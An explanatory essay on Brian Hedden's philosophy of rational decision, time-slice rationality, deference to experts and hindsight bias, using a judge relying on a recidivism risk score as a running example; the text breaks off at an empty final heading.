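# Brian Hedden on judging decisions and predictions by evidence, and what it means for algorithms

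## Judging a choice by what the decider believed

Brian Hedden is a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on rational choice, evidence and the fairness of predictive algorithms. He earned his doctorate there in 2012, worked at Oxford, Sydney and the Australian National University, and returned in 2025 to a post shared between philosophy and computing, according to MIT EECS's *Using reason, again and again*. Much of his work bears on how to assess a decision, or the prediction behind it, once the outcome is known.

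Suppose a court uses a program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. One defendant gets a score of 0.2, the judge releases him, and he reoffends within months. Neither the score nor the decision was necessarily wrong. A risk score, as Hedden uses the term in his 2021 paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a person will do the thing predicted. A score of 0.2 therefore means an estimated one-in-five chance of reoffending. Even if the score was a bad one, a judge with every reason to trust it may have decided sensibly. Evaluating both the score and the decision requires an account of what makes a decision rational and a separate account of what makes a prediction well founded. Hedden's early paper "Options and the Subjective Ought" is about decisions.

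### The subjective ought

The paper forms a chapter of Hedden's doctoral thesis. Hedden (2012) begins *Consistency in Choice and Credence* with a friend who has a headache. You have some pills that you justifiably believe to be painkillers, but they are rat poison. You ought not to hand them over in the objective sense of "ought", which depends on how the world is. But given what you believe, there is also a sense in which you ought to, and this remains true whatever happens after your friend swallows them. Hedden calls this the subjective ought.

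Hedden gives the subjective ought three roles. It should guide action, so a person must typically be in a position to know what they subjectively ought to do, though they need not work through a theory to find out. It should also be a basis for evaluating people, so you are exempt from blame if you hand over the pills in good faith, however badly things go. And it helps predict behaviour, because an observer who knows what a rational person believes and wants can expect that person to do what they subjectively ought to do. Hindsight is a poor standard here because the subjective ought must guide action, and nobody can follow advice that depends on facts they will learn only afterwards.

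Decision theorists make the idea precise with two ingredients. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(O|A)U(O)

The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the person's credence that the outcome will come about given A, multiplied by the outcome's utility. The usual advice is to choose the act with the highest total. Hedden has since defended a different weighting in "Counterfactual Decision Theory" (2023), which ranks acts by what would likely happen if they were done. An act therefore doesn't rank higher merely because it is a sign of a good outcome. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the founders of causal decision theory, the theory Hedden meant to improve on,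 already held this view.

Either way, we can't use the formula to advise someone until we specify which propositions are their options, because A can be any proposition. For example, the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has enormous expected utility, and the proposition that someone discovered a cure and also put $10,000 in your bank account has even more. But there is no sense in which you ought now to bring either of them about.

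### What a person chooses between

Hedden puts three requirements on an option. You must be able to bring it about, and you must believe that you can. Your options must also "supervene" on your beliefs and desires, meaning that anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options. He considers three natural accounts of options and finds that each violates at least one requirement.

On the first account, an option is anything you can in fact do. Hedden's counterexample is Jane, a hiker who comes to a creek. She can ford it, which means reaching the other side, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording has the highest expected utility, since it lets her carry on without a detour. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Surely it isn't true that she ought to ford the creek, or that she would be irrational to stay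 out of it.

The formula goes wrong here because "fording" the creek means getting across it. Given that Jane fords the creek, the probability that she tries and gets swept away is zero, so the outcome she fears most drops out of the sum. Schwarz (2020) gives a stranger example of the same problem in *Objects of Choice*. Raising your arms entails that you are not paralysed. If raising your arms were an option, your wish not to be paralysed would count in favour of raising them, which is absurd.

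The first account also breaks the third requirement. A hypothetical Twin Jane has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires but lacks the strength to cross the creek. On this account, Jane ought to ford it and Twin Jane ought to go home, though neither can tell which of the two she is. It also implies that if both turn back, Jane deserves criticism and Twin Jane has done the right thing, even though they behaved the same way from the same state of mind.

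On the second account, options are whatever you believe you can do. This solves the problem of the doubting Jane and gives the twins the same options. But if Jane is confident and mistaken, the theory implies that she ought to do something impossible and is open to criticism for failing. The third account, on which options are the things you know you can do, avoids this because nobody can know a falsehood. For the same reason, it gives the twins different options again. If both are confident they can ford, fording is an option for Jane, who is right, but not for Twin Jane, who is wrong and has no way to find out from where she stands.

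Hedden's own proposal, Options-as-Decisions, is that your options at a given moment are all and only the decisions you can make at that moment. Strictly, they are the propositions of the form "S decides at t to do such-and-such" that S can bring about. No two of them can be true together, and the list leaves none out. Jane's options are deciding to ford, deciding to head upstream, deciding to turn back, and so on.

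Whether this meets the three requirements depends on what limits a person's power to decide. Hedden borrows one answer from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that you can decide to do something as long as you don't believe the decision would be ineffective. On that view, your beliefs alone determine which decisions you can make. Others might add that desires matter too, since a strong enough aversion to murder could stop someone from deciding to commit one. Even then, a person's options depend only on their mental states, so someone who knows their own beliefs and desires will know their options.

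Some numbers (invented for illustration) show how much turns on the change. Let a successful crossing be worth 10 to Jane, a failed attempt −40, and turning back 0. Her credence that she would make it is 0.6. Then:

- EU(Jane fords) = 1 × 10 = 10
- EU(Jane decides to ford) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−40) = −10
- EU(Jane decides to turn back) = 0

Fording is easily the best choice if it counts as an option, but the decision to ford is the worst of the three, and it stays worse than turning back until Jane's credence in success passes 0.8. The calculation also shows a weakness in Hedden's second requirement. At a credence of 0.79, many people would say that Jane believes she can cross, yet deciding to try still has a slightly negative value, −0.5. Believing that you can do something is too weak a test when failure would be bad enough, and Hedden dropped the belief requirement in his 2015 book for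 a similar reason. Options-as-Decisions doesn't need the requirement, because its calculation already includes the chance of failure.

The sum also includes any bad effects of making the decision itself. Hedden imagines someone who would like to skip church and thinks that God punishes people who decide to stay away but forgives those who oversleep. Staying home might score well overall if the person would most likely do so by oversleeping. But deciding to stay home scores very badly, and it is the only one of the two the person can choose.

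### Koon's objection

The third requirement is the weak point. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon who watches someone's brain and will step in if they are about to make a certain decision. The demon makes that decision impossible without changing the person's beliefs or desires. Hedden answered in 2012 that no rational requirements apply to people in that position.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, thinks this excuses far too many people. Suppose you can invest your savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper, and a guardian angel would intervene only if you were about to choose the woodchipper. If you buy the tickets, it would be very odd for her presence to excuse your gambling. By 2015 Hedden had narrowed the exemption to cases where the demon blocks the option that looks best, so Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would block the investment.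 Someone who then chose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets would still be acting irrationally.

These cases are awkward for Hedden, but Koon also has a general argument, which needs no demons:

1. For any person at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who dies immediately afterwards, hit by an unseen bus, say.
2. That duplicate cannot carry out any option, because even making a decision takes some time.
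3. An option must be something the person is able to do, so the duplicate has no options.
4. Options depend only on mental states, so anyone who shares the duplicate's mental state has no options either.
5. Everyone could have such a duplicate. So nobody ever has any options.

The conclusion is absurd, so some part of the argument must be wrong, and step 2 is the obvious candidate. Hedden has said in another context that an ideally rational agent would need no time to meet the demands of rationality. Koon points out that this would only make the rest of us imperfect, whereas the argument concludes that we have no options at all. Hedden could instead extend his exemption and say that the doomed duplicate is under no rational requirements. This seems right about the duplicate, but then whether the subjective ought applies to someone at all depends on the traffic, which is the kind of outside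 fact the third requirement was meant to exclude.

Koon gives up the third requirement and keeps the first, since without the first people would be at fault for failing to cure cancer. Giving up the third has considerable drawbacks. Two people with identical minds can now differ in what they ought to do, so a person cannot always know what they ought to do, even with perfect self-knowledge. The subjective ought serves all three of its purposes imperfectly. Hedden's wider programme of time-slice rationality, based on the idea that the demands of rationality depend only on a person's present mental state, fails for choice. The main reason for restricting options to decisions also disappears. Koon would include bodily movements too, and treats an option as a complete combination of the smallest movements of muscle and mind that the person can control.

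Schwarz agrees that outside facts help settle which decisions a person can make, but adds that descriptions of decisions can be too coarse. A marksman adjusting to the wind chooses among thousands of slightly different postures, and "he decides to hit the target" doesn't distinguish between them. Schwarz still thinks options-as-decisions is on the right track. A later paper, *mystery agency*, even argues that it is "almost correct" to picture people as having an infallible power to will things, whatever their circumstances.

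Koon's argument does less damage on the question of hindsight than it seems to, because it concerns which options a person has. Koon doesn't dispute that the person's credences and utilities determine how those options rank. The lesson of the creek example also still holds. On Koon's account, "ford the creek" is too coarse to be an option, and Jane can choose only to take a first step into the water. If that step commits her to the attempt, it is still worth −10 with the same numbers.

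### A sensible decision on a bad belief

Hedden's theory takes a person's beliefs as given, which might seem too lenient. He considers this worry using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to write an article. The best course is to accept and write it, and the worst is to accept and never write it. The professor believes that if he accepted, he would never write it, so he ought to decide to decline. If he had no good evidence for this belief, Hedden faults the belief and not the decision. The professor was epistemically irrational, meaning that his belief did not fit his evidence, but he was practically rational, because declining made sense given what he believed. If his evidence was good but misleading, he was not irrational at all, even though he could have achieved a better outcome.

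The 2012 paper does not discuss algorithms, so applying its view to the courtroom is an extrapolation, though the later fairness paper also distinguishes predictions from the decisions people base on them. Suppose the judge adopts the score of 0.2 as a credence, and values a release that goes well at 10, a release followed by a new crime at −30, and detention at 0. Deciding to release is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so the judge ought to do it. Now suppose the evidence in the file actually supported a probability of 0.5, which would make release worth −10. On Hedden's view, the decision was still sensible for someone who believed 0.2. The criticism should be directed at the 0.2, and perhaps also at the judge's trust in the program, if there was no good reason for it.

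Many would reject this division of blame and say that a judge who frees someone because of a careless belief has made a bad decision. Hedden allows that one could define the subjective ought by what a person ought to believe instead of what they do believe, and says his arguments about options would still work. Koon, following Derek Parfit, would keep both versions, one relative to beliefs and the other to evidence. On the evidence-relative version, the release was a mistake whether or not the defendant reoffended, because the file supported 0.5 when the judge read it.

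## Judging a belief by the evidence held at the time

Whether the file supported 0.5 is a question about the evidence held at a particular time. People learn things and forget them, so the same person can have good grounds for a belief on Monday and none by Friday. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden (2015) argues that what someone ought to believe at a given moment depends on their total evidence at that moment, including background information. Earlier beliefs don't count, and neither does evidence the person has since lost. The "time-slice" in the title is a person as they are at one moment.

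The paper opens with a case that seems to count against this view. Fickle Frank is a physicist who believes the many-universes interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, the Copenhagen interpretation by mid-morning, a third at lunch and a fourth by afternoon tea, though he learns nothing new. Meanwhile, physicists at a conference in Frankfurt defend at least a dozen interpretations between them. Frank seems irrational while the physicists at the conference don't, which suggests that people must keep their beliefs in line with their own earlier beliefs but not with other people's.

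Hedden instead attributes the contrast to evidence. On a natural reading of the story, the physicists have different evidence, so they may disagree. Frank has the same evidence all day, so his belief should stay the same. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too.

### Why earlier beliefs don't count

The view has two theses. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes you ought to have now never depend directly on your attitudes at other times. Past beliefs can matter only through their effects on your present state of mind. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about what you thought or will think at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about what other people think. The book *Reasons without Persons*, also from 2015, extends the view to preferences and choices. In a summary of the book, Hedden (2017) compares your earlier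 and later selves to two separate agents.

One reason to judge beliefs this way comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and vaporises her body, and at that moment creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Suppose Lefty immediately learns something new. To work out what she should now believe, we need to know what evidence she has, but we don't need to know whether she is Pre. If a rule tied a person's beliefs to their own earlier beliefs, we would have to settle whether she is Pre first.

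The other motive is a mild internalism, the idea that being rational means believing sensibly given your perspective on the world. Hedden takes that perspective to consist of your present mental states. This internalism doesn't require perfect insight into your own mind. It is also compatible with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that your evidence is everything you know, because Williamson counts knowledge as a mental state.

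### Two roads to Shangri La

Bayesians, who represent rational belief with probabilities, usually accept a rule that violates Synchronicity. According to Conditionalization, when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in any hypothesis H should equal your old credence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H|E)

Hedden tests the rule on a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Two roads lead to Shangri La, and a fair coin determines which you take. If it lands heads, you go by the mountains and always remember the journey. If it lands tails, you go by the sea, but as you enter the city you lose that memory and gain a false one of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. While you can see them, your credence that you took the mountain road should be about 1. Once you are in the city, it should fall to 0.5, because you would seem to remember the mountains whichever road you had taken.

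Conditionalization doesn't allow the fall in credence, because it changes credences only when you learn something, and on arrival you learn nothing new that bears on the route. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. You may be certain today that you had cereal for breakfast, and the rule requires you to stay certain of it years after you have forgotten. Hedden comments, "But this is crazy!" A defender could reply that the rule doesn't cover forgetting, but then it needs a supplement.

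Hedden's replacement, Synchronic Conditionalization, leaves out the old credences:

credence in H now = P(H|E)

Here E is your total evidence now, and P is the uniquely rational prior, a probability function that represents how plausible each proposition is before any evidence comes in. In the city, your relevant evidence is an apparent memory that both roads are certain to produce:

P(mountains | apparent memory) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

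The two rules differ when someone loses evidence. They give the same results for someone who only gains evidence, because conditioning on one piece and then another is the same as conditioning on both at once.

The best-known argument for the old rule is that breaking it costs money. Suppose your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but if you learned E your credence in H would be only 0.65. A bookmaker offers you two bets now and a third if E turns out true, adding a cent each time to tempt you. Each bet looks exactly fair to you when you take it. These are the payoffs in dollars:

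| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | +25 | +5 | −35 | −5 |
| E and not H | −75 | +5 | +65 | −5 |
| Not E | 0 | −5 | no bet | −5 |

You lose $5 whatever happens and gain at most 2 cents in return. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Hedden thinks the argument begs the question. Two people with different opinions can each act sensibly and still produce a result that both consider worse than another they could have reached, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The argument depends on the assumption that this can't happen to two time-slices of one person without irrationality, which Hedden denies. He also doesn't accept that you ought to avoid the whole sequence of bets, because on his Options-as-Decisions view you choose only among present decisions.

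The bettor still looks foolish, and Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers an explanation that Hedden could accept. If you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back, you seem irrational even if you wanted each trade when you made it. Doody suggests that people have a standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves, and the second trade makes such a story hard to tell. Because you have that desire when you make the second trade, acting against it can be irrational at that moment.

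### One rational response to the evidence

Hedden can fault Frank without mentioning his past only if Frank's evidence supports a single answer. He therefore defends Uniqueness, the thesis that for any body of total evidence there is exactly one rational state of belief. If Uniqueness is true, at least three of Frank's four opinions were irrational when he held them. If all four were permissible, Hedden would need a further rule to forbid switching between them.

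Permissivists hold that the same evidence can allow more than one rational response. The philosopher Gideon Rosen gives the example of juries, whose members can disagree about a difficult case without anyone being unreasonable. Hedden replies that jurors who hear the same testimony bring different memories and background information, so their total evidence differs. He adds that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being less rational than the rest of us. He also finds it plausible that jurors should converge once they learn that they disagree.

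A better argument for permissivism is that good reasoning involves competing values. The simplest hypothesis isn't always the one that explains most, and there may be no correct way to trade simplicity against explanatory power. Hedden answers that you should have an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probability functions, one for each permissible weighting, instead of picking a favourite weighting. This saves Uniqueness but makes it less useful. If the judge's evidence supports an imprecise credence from 0.2 to 0.3, then with the values used earlier, the expected value of releasing the defendant ranges from 2 to −2, and the evidence doesn't settle whether to do it.

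Nobody has produced a formula for the rational prior either, as Hedden concedes. He says that moderate permissivists also need informal standards, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, to rule out absurd priors. In *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of the book, Lenman (2017) objects that Synchronic Conditionalization amounts to the advice to have the credences we ought to have given our evidence, which is good advice but "a little empty". The objection seems right if the rule has to guide people, who may be unsure what their evidence supports, but it matters less if the rule only states what makes a belief rational.

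### Whom to believe

Impartiality needs a rule for learning from other opinions, your own future ones included. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle tells you to adopt now whatever credence you expect to have later. This works for an envelope of blood test results. If you know that you will be optimistic once you open it, you should be optimistic already. But if you expect to think after a night's drinking that you can drive home safely, you shouldn't think so now. The self who opens the envelope has more evidence and evaluates it well, while the drunk one reasons badly. Hedden argues that these differences matter just as much when the opinion belongs to someone else, such as a weather forecaster. His replacement is Expert Deference:

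P(H | A is an expert whose credence in H is n) = n

P stands for your own credences, and an expert is someone who has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. If you are sure the forecaster is an expert and has credence 0.7 in rain, your credence in rain should also be 0.7.

The rule would be useless if you could know that two experts disagreed. Hedden rules this out using Robert Aumann's theorem that if two people start from the same prior and their credences in H are common knowledge between them, those credences are equal. Experts have all your evidence, so if you know both their credences, the experts know them too. A more general proof that the rule is consistent assumes that you are certain what the rational prior is and that people know exactly what evidence they have and lack. These assumptions are strong, but he shows that the corresponding defence of Reflection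 needs equally strong ones, even after its obvious exceptions are removed.

Lenman objects that no such experts exist, since an actual forecaster hasn't looked out of your window. Hedden suspects that proper deference to real experts will usually approximate the formal rule, but Lenman doubts that this means much when the idealisation is so extreme. The paper doesn't discuss courtrooms, but the definition is demanding there. A risk program is not an expert for a judge who has any evidence the program lacks, even if the program is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about one in five of the people it scores at 0.2 go on to reoffend.

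Deference also supplies a new argument for Uniqueness. In *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, Greco and Hedden (2016) argue that people rate beliefs as rational partly to identify whom to trust. If you judge someone's belief rational, and have no relevant evidence that they lack, you are committed to sharing it. Suppose two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.3 and 0.6 in a claim, and you judge both rational. If you have no further evidence, you are committed to adopting both credences, which is impossible. Permissivists could avoid this problem by deferring only to people who weigh evidence the way they do. But then they would defer no more to rational people with other standards than to irrational people, so judging a belief rational would no longer help them decide whom to trust.

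The ratings also help with planning. Robinson Crusoe has nobody to defer to, but he must still plan what to think if he finds unfamiliar berries. If he judges two conflicting credences rational on the same evidence, and plans to have whichever is rational, his plans conflict. He could instead plan to use whatever standards he has at the time. Greco and Hedden answer with an example. Suppose you believe that the Democrats will win an election you will bet on next week, and a pill would make you believe the opposite without giving you any new evidence. If you want to win the bet, you should refuse the pill, so you can't regard the other belief as just as good.

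These arguments depend on how closely judgments of rationality are tied to deference and planning. A permissivist can reply that calling a colleague's opinion reasonable doesn't commit anyone to sharing it. Greco and Hedden accept that other notions of rationality have other uses, including one concerned mainly with consistency, so they defend Uniqueness only for the notion people use to decide whom to trust.

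### Forgetting because of a bias

Suppose someone's racial bias makes them want a hypothesis to be true and causes them to forget the evidence against it. The evidence they still remember supports the hypothesis, and they believe it. This is the hardest case for time-slice rationality, because the problem with the belief seems to be its history.

Hedden holds that a belief can be rational even if bias made the person lose evidence against it. If the bias persists, the person is irrational for having it, but the belief may still fit their remaining evidence. If the bias has gone, neither the person nor the belief need be irrational. He compares this with a bias that keeps someone away from the bookshops and conferences where they would have met the contrary evidence. If they have no reason to suspect this, he thinks their belief is rational, and it is hard to see why losing evidence should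 be worse than never having had it. He also imagines a bias that triggers a seizure, which happens to wipe out exactly the unwelcome evidence. He thinks nobody intuitively finds the resulting belief irrational, and he doubts that anyone can explain, without circular reasoning, why losing evidence to bias in the usual way is different.

The forgetter is still worse off epistemically. Their belief probably isn't knowledge even if it is true, since they might well have held it if it were false. But Hedden regards this as a misfortune, like other forgetting. He does not excuse the more common kind of motivated reasoning, in which people still have the unwelcome evidence but ignore it. That evidence is part of their total evidence, so a belief held without regard to it is irrational.

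Whether an estimate is rational can therefore depend on whether the judge ignored a fact or forgot it. A biased judge who remembers that a defendant has a steady job but gives it no weight makes an irrational estimate of risk, but the same estimate can be rational if the bias has erased the fact from the judge's memory. It is hard to say when a fact counts as forgotten, because a judge who isn't thinking of it may still recall it when prompted. The defendant would have a grievance in either case. Hedden's verdict on the final belief is plausible, but it leaves open what, if anything, was wrong with the process that produced that belief.

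### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants that a person's present mental state settles what they ought to believe at each moment, but argues that rationality demands more than this. A person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over a stretch of time. Podgorski thinks that some rational requirements can likewise be violated only over time, and that they apply to processes such as reasoning, in which mental states cause one another. These requirements needn't mention personal identity, and they are consistent with internalism because whether someone meets them depends only on what happens in the mind during the process.

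In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie loves to break promises, but superstition makes her keep any promise made on the thirteenth. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You begin to form the belief that she will come, and at the exact moment you finish, you forget the date. Your evidence then supports the belief that she won't come. But to have formed that belief instead, you would have had to ignore excellent evidence the whole time you were reasoning. Podgorski concludes that the rational belief to form was that she would come, even though your evidence no longer supported it once you had formed it.

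In another example, one thinker reasons from some evidence to a conclusion. A second thinker begins the same reasoning, but lightning stops it halfway. Another bolt puts a third thinker into the mental state the second would have been in next, and the third completes the reasoning. Taken together, the second and third thinkers' mental states match the first thinker's moment by moment, but only the first formed a belief in response to evidence.

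Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness is enough to show that Frank is irrational. If a person's evidence includes their beliefs, Frank's evidence changes every time he changes his mind. If it consists of what he knows, his instability may destroy some of that knowledge. If it is only his present experience, it is too limited to support much. This is a gap in Hedden's argument, since his 2015 paper deliberately leaves open what evidence is.

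In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) finds the particular cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning. Such requirements would be derivative, because a pattern of reasoning would be rational only insofar as it tends to help people meet the requirements that apply at each moment. He had conceded less in his book's chapter *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), where he treats reasoning as a self-help tool for creatures with limited minds and holds that a theory of ideal rationality need not provide norms for it.

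The concession lets Hedden criticise the method of Professor Lucky, a character Lenman invented who forms beliefs at random and by colossal luck always believes what her evidence supports. Each of her beliefs fits her evidence, but guessing doesn't tend to produce beliefs that do. The concession doesn't help with the biased forgetter, because a person who loses unwelcome evidence can still have beliefs that fit the evidence that remains. A norm that exists only to secure that fit therefore gives no reason to condemn the forgetting.

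## What an outcome can show about earlier evidence

Suppose the released defendant reoffends, and a reviewer then opens his file to find out whether it supported a 0.2 or a 0.5 probability of reoffending when the judge read it. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), Hedden argues that the reviewer should often take the new crime into account. The judge's evidence is still what matters, but the new crime can help the reviewer work out what that evidence was and what it supported. This goes against the natural advice, which is to forget the new crime and look only at the file. Psychologists have found that people are bad at doing that, and they call the failure hindsight bias.

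### The experiments

The classic study is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some estimated from the passage alone how likely each of four outcomes had been. Others first read a sentence reporting one of the four as the true outcome. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so most of the reports were false. In one run, students with no report gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Each of the 24 outcomes received a higher average estimate when it was reported as true, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

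Telling people to ignore the report barely helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they hadn't known what happened, the average gain was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when the task was to guess how uninformed students had answered.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. But Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the effect in a wide variety of settings, in and outside the laboratory.

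Hedden takes his illustrations from legal research. For *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), Hastie, Schkade and Payne showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railroad with a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them judged whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains there. The rest learned that an accident had happened and judged whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (2002), Hastie and Viscusi report that 33% of citizens decided against the railroad in foresight and 67% in hindsight in the same scenario. Among experienced trial judges, the figures were 15% and 25%. Because the foresight and hindsight groups answered different questions, the gap between them doesn't measure how much learning of the accident changed people's estimates of the danger.

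The therapist study is cleaner in this respect. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, Labine and Labine (1996) gave 297 community residents cases about the treatment of a potentially dangerous patient. Some read that the patient became violent, some that he didn't, and some read no ending. Those who read that he became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

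### Two reasons to revise the estimate

Let S be the degree to which the earlier evidence supported a hypothesis H. You may not know what S is, but you can have an expectation of it, which is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely you think each one is. On Hedden's definition, you show hindsight bias if

E(S | H) > E(S)

When you learn that H is true, you raise your estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported H. Hedden thinks this is often rational, for two independent reasons.

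You rarely know everything the earlier person knew. A long-time railroad employee has seen the track and a therapist has sat in the room with the patient, and no short briefing conveys everything they noticed. If the train did derail, it becomes more likely that the employee's unreported observations pointed to a derailment. This assumes that evidence is more often a good guide than a misleading one, which Hedden thinks nobody can deny without falling into scepticism. If you learned that a demon was planting misleading evidence, the derailment should instead make you think it less likely that the observations pointed that way. Hart and Rinott (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Posterior Probabilities*. Someone who already knows the truth should expect a new signal to raise, on average, the probability that a Bayesian gives to the truth.

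The other reason applies even if you have every scrap of the earlier evidence, because you can still be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines that you have raw data on exposure to a chemical and a rare cancer, but can't remember how to write down one step of the regression. Done one way, the analysis gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer. Done the other way, it gives 0.001. You have no idea which is right, so your credence that a particular exposed person will get the cancer is 0.5. Then you learn that the person did. Your credence in the first version of the formula should now be

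(0.5 × 0.999) / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.999

The data are the same as before, but you now have a very good idea of how to read them.

Many everyday judgments involve weighing simplicity against fit with the data. If the simpler of two hypotheses turns out to be true, that is some evidence that simplicity deserved more weight. So even if Uniqueness is true, people may not know which answer their evidence supports, and outcomes can help them find out.

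Hedden also has a more general argument. For any two propositions,

P(A|B) > P(A) if and only if P(B|A) > P(B)

because both sides amount to saying that A and B are true together more often than they would be if they were independent. Now, most philosophers accept that if you learn that your evidence strongly supports H, you should become more confident of H. They call information of this sort higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what your evidence supports. By symmetry, learning H should make you more confident that your evidence strongly supported it. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, compare this to a coin. Learning that a coin is biased towards heads makes heads more likely, and for the same reason seeing it land heads makes the bias more likely.

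They conclude that nearly every piece of evidence is partly higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what your other evidence supports. This is awkward for philosophers who think Conditionalization fails when there is higher-order evidence, since it would then fail almost everywhere. Elmitt (2026) argues that this threat comes from confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that their conclusion does not itself threaten Conditionalization.

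### How far the estimate should move

An invented example shows how large the shift should be. Suppose you think the evidence supported H either to degree 0.2 or to degree 0.6, and find these equally likely, so your expectation is 0.4. Suppose also that if you knew the degree of support, you would adopt it as your credence in H. H is three times as likely if the support was 0.6 as it is if the support was 0.2. So:

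- E(S | H) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5
- E(S | not H) = ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.2 = ⅓

In general, E(S | H) is E(S²)/E(S), so learning H raises the expectation by

Var(S) / E(S)

where Var(S) is the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible values are. Here that is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. If you were certain what the evidence supported, the variance would be zero and the outcome should change nothing. That is why nobody should revise the odds of a coin they know to be fair after it lands heads.

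A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is far too small to show that H was obvious. You are now certain of H, but your estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported it can't go above 0.6, the highest figure you took seriously, and there is still a one-in-four chance that the support was only 0.2. You could conclude that anyone should have predicted H only if you had already thought the evidence might make H nearly certain.

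The formula also gives a rough check on whether Fischhoff's students could have been rational. Since the question was about what the passage supported, a rise from 33.8% to 57.2% would be rational for someone whose doubts had a standard deviation of about 0.28. Someone would have that much doubt if they thought the passage was equally likely to make a British victory 6% or 62% probable. That is a lot of doubt, though perhaps not absurd after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The average gain of 10.8 points, from an average starting point of 25%, would be rational with a standard deviation of only about 0.16.

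The truth of H doesn't affect how strongly the evidence supported it. If the defendant's file supported a 0.2 probability of reoffending, it did so whether or not he later reoffended. Only the reviewer's estimate of what the file supported should change. Hedden also grants that people can shift their estimates too far, or shift them because they want closure or to protect their self-esteem.

The argument also doesn't justify outcome bias, which is rating a decision as worse because it ended badly. With the values used earlier, releasing the defendant was worthwhile only if his chance of reoffending was below 0.25. Suppose a reviewer thinks the file supported a risk of either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The new crime should raise the reviewer's estimate of the supported risk from 0.2 to 0.25, so release no longer looks better than detention. This is a legitimate use of the outcome,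 although on Hedden's view of decisions, any criticism should still be of the judge's risk estimate. A second reviewer shows outcome bias if he is certain that the file supported 0.2 but marks the release down anyway because someone got hurt.

There is some evidence that one effect can occur without the other. For *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists*, researchers gave 235 psychiatrists hypothetical cases and told half of them that a suicide or homicide had followed the patient's release. Knowing this affected their estimates of the risk but not their judgments of negligence. In the railroad study, raising the damage from $240,000 to $24 million made no difference to any measure, which is hard to explain if people were simply punishing harm.

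### Whether an ideal reasoner would need hindsight

Hedden's second reason depends on uncertainty about what the evidence supports. One might think that a perfectly rational person wouldn't have any, because facts about evidential support seem to be discoverable by reasoning alone, like the truths of logic, and a perfect reasoner would presumably have discovered them all. The variance would then be zero, and hindsight bias would be rational only for people who were already less than perfectly rational.

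Hedden's first response is that this would make hindsight bias much less embarrassing. Everyone already knows that humans aren't logically omniscient, and revising an uncertain estimate is a sensible way to cope. But he also doubts that perfect reasoners would be certain. Being perfect at logic might not tell you how much weight simplicity deserves. Perfect reasoners might be uncertain even about logic. The philosopher David Christensen describes an ideal reasoner who correctly proves a theorem and then hears that someone put a drug in her coffee. The drug causes all but 1% of people to make subtle logical mistakes without noticing. She has made no mistake, but it would be unreasonable for her to be certain of that, and therefore of the theorem.

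The drug case shows that an ideal reasoner can be uncertain, but she is uncertain because someone gave her a reason to distrust herself. Without such a reason, her doubts might be tiny, which would make the rational shift tiny too. The point about simplicity supports Hedden better, because more care won't remove that uncertainty. But it is in tension with his earlier proof that Expert Deference is consistent, which assumed certainty about the rational prior. Hedden doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument here. His first reason holds without one, because even a perfect reasoner can be unsure what someone else saw.

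### Whether the experiments reveal a bias

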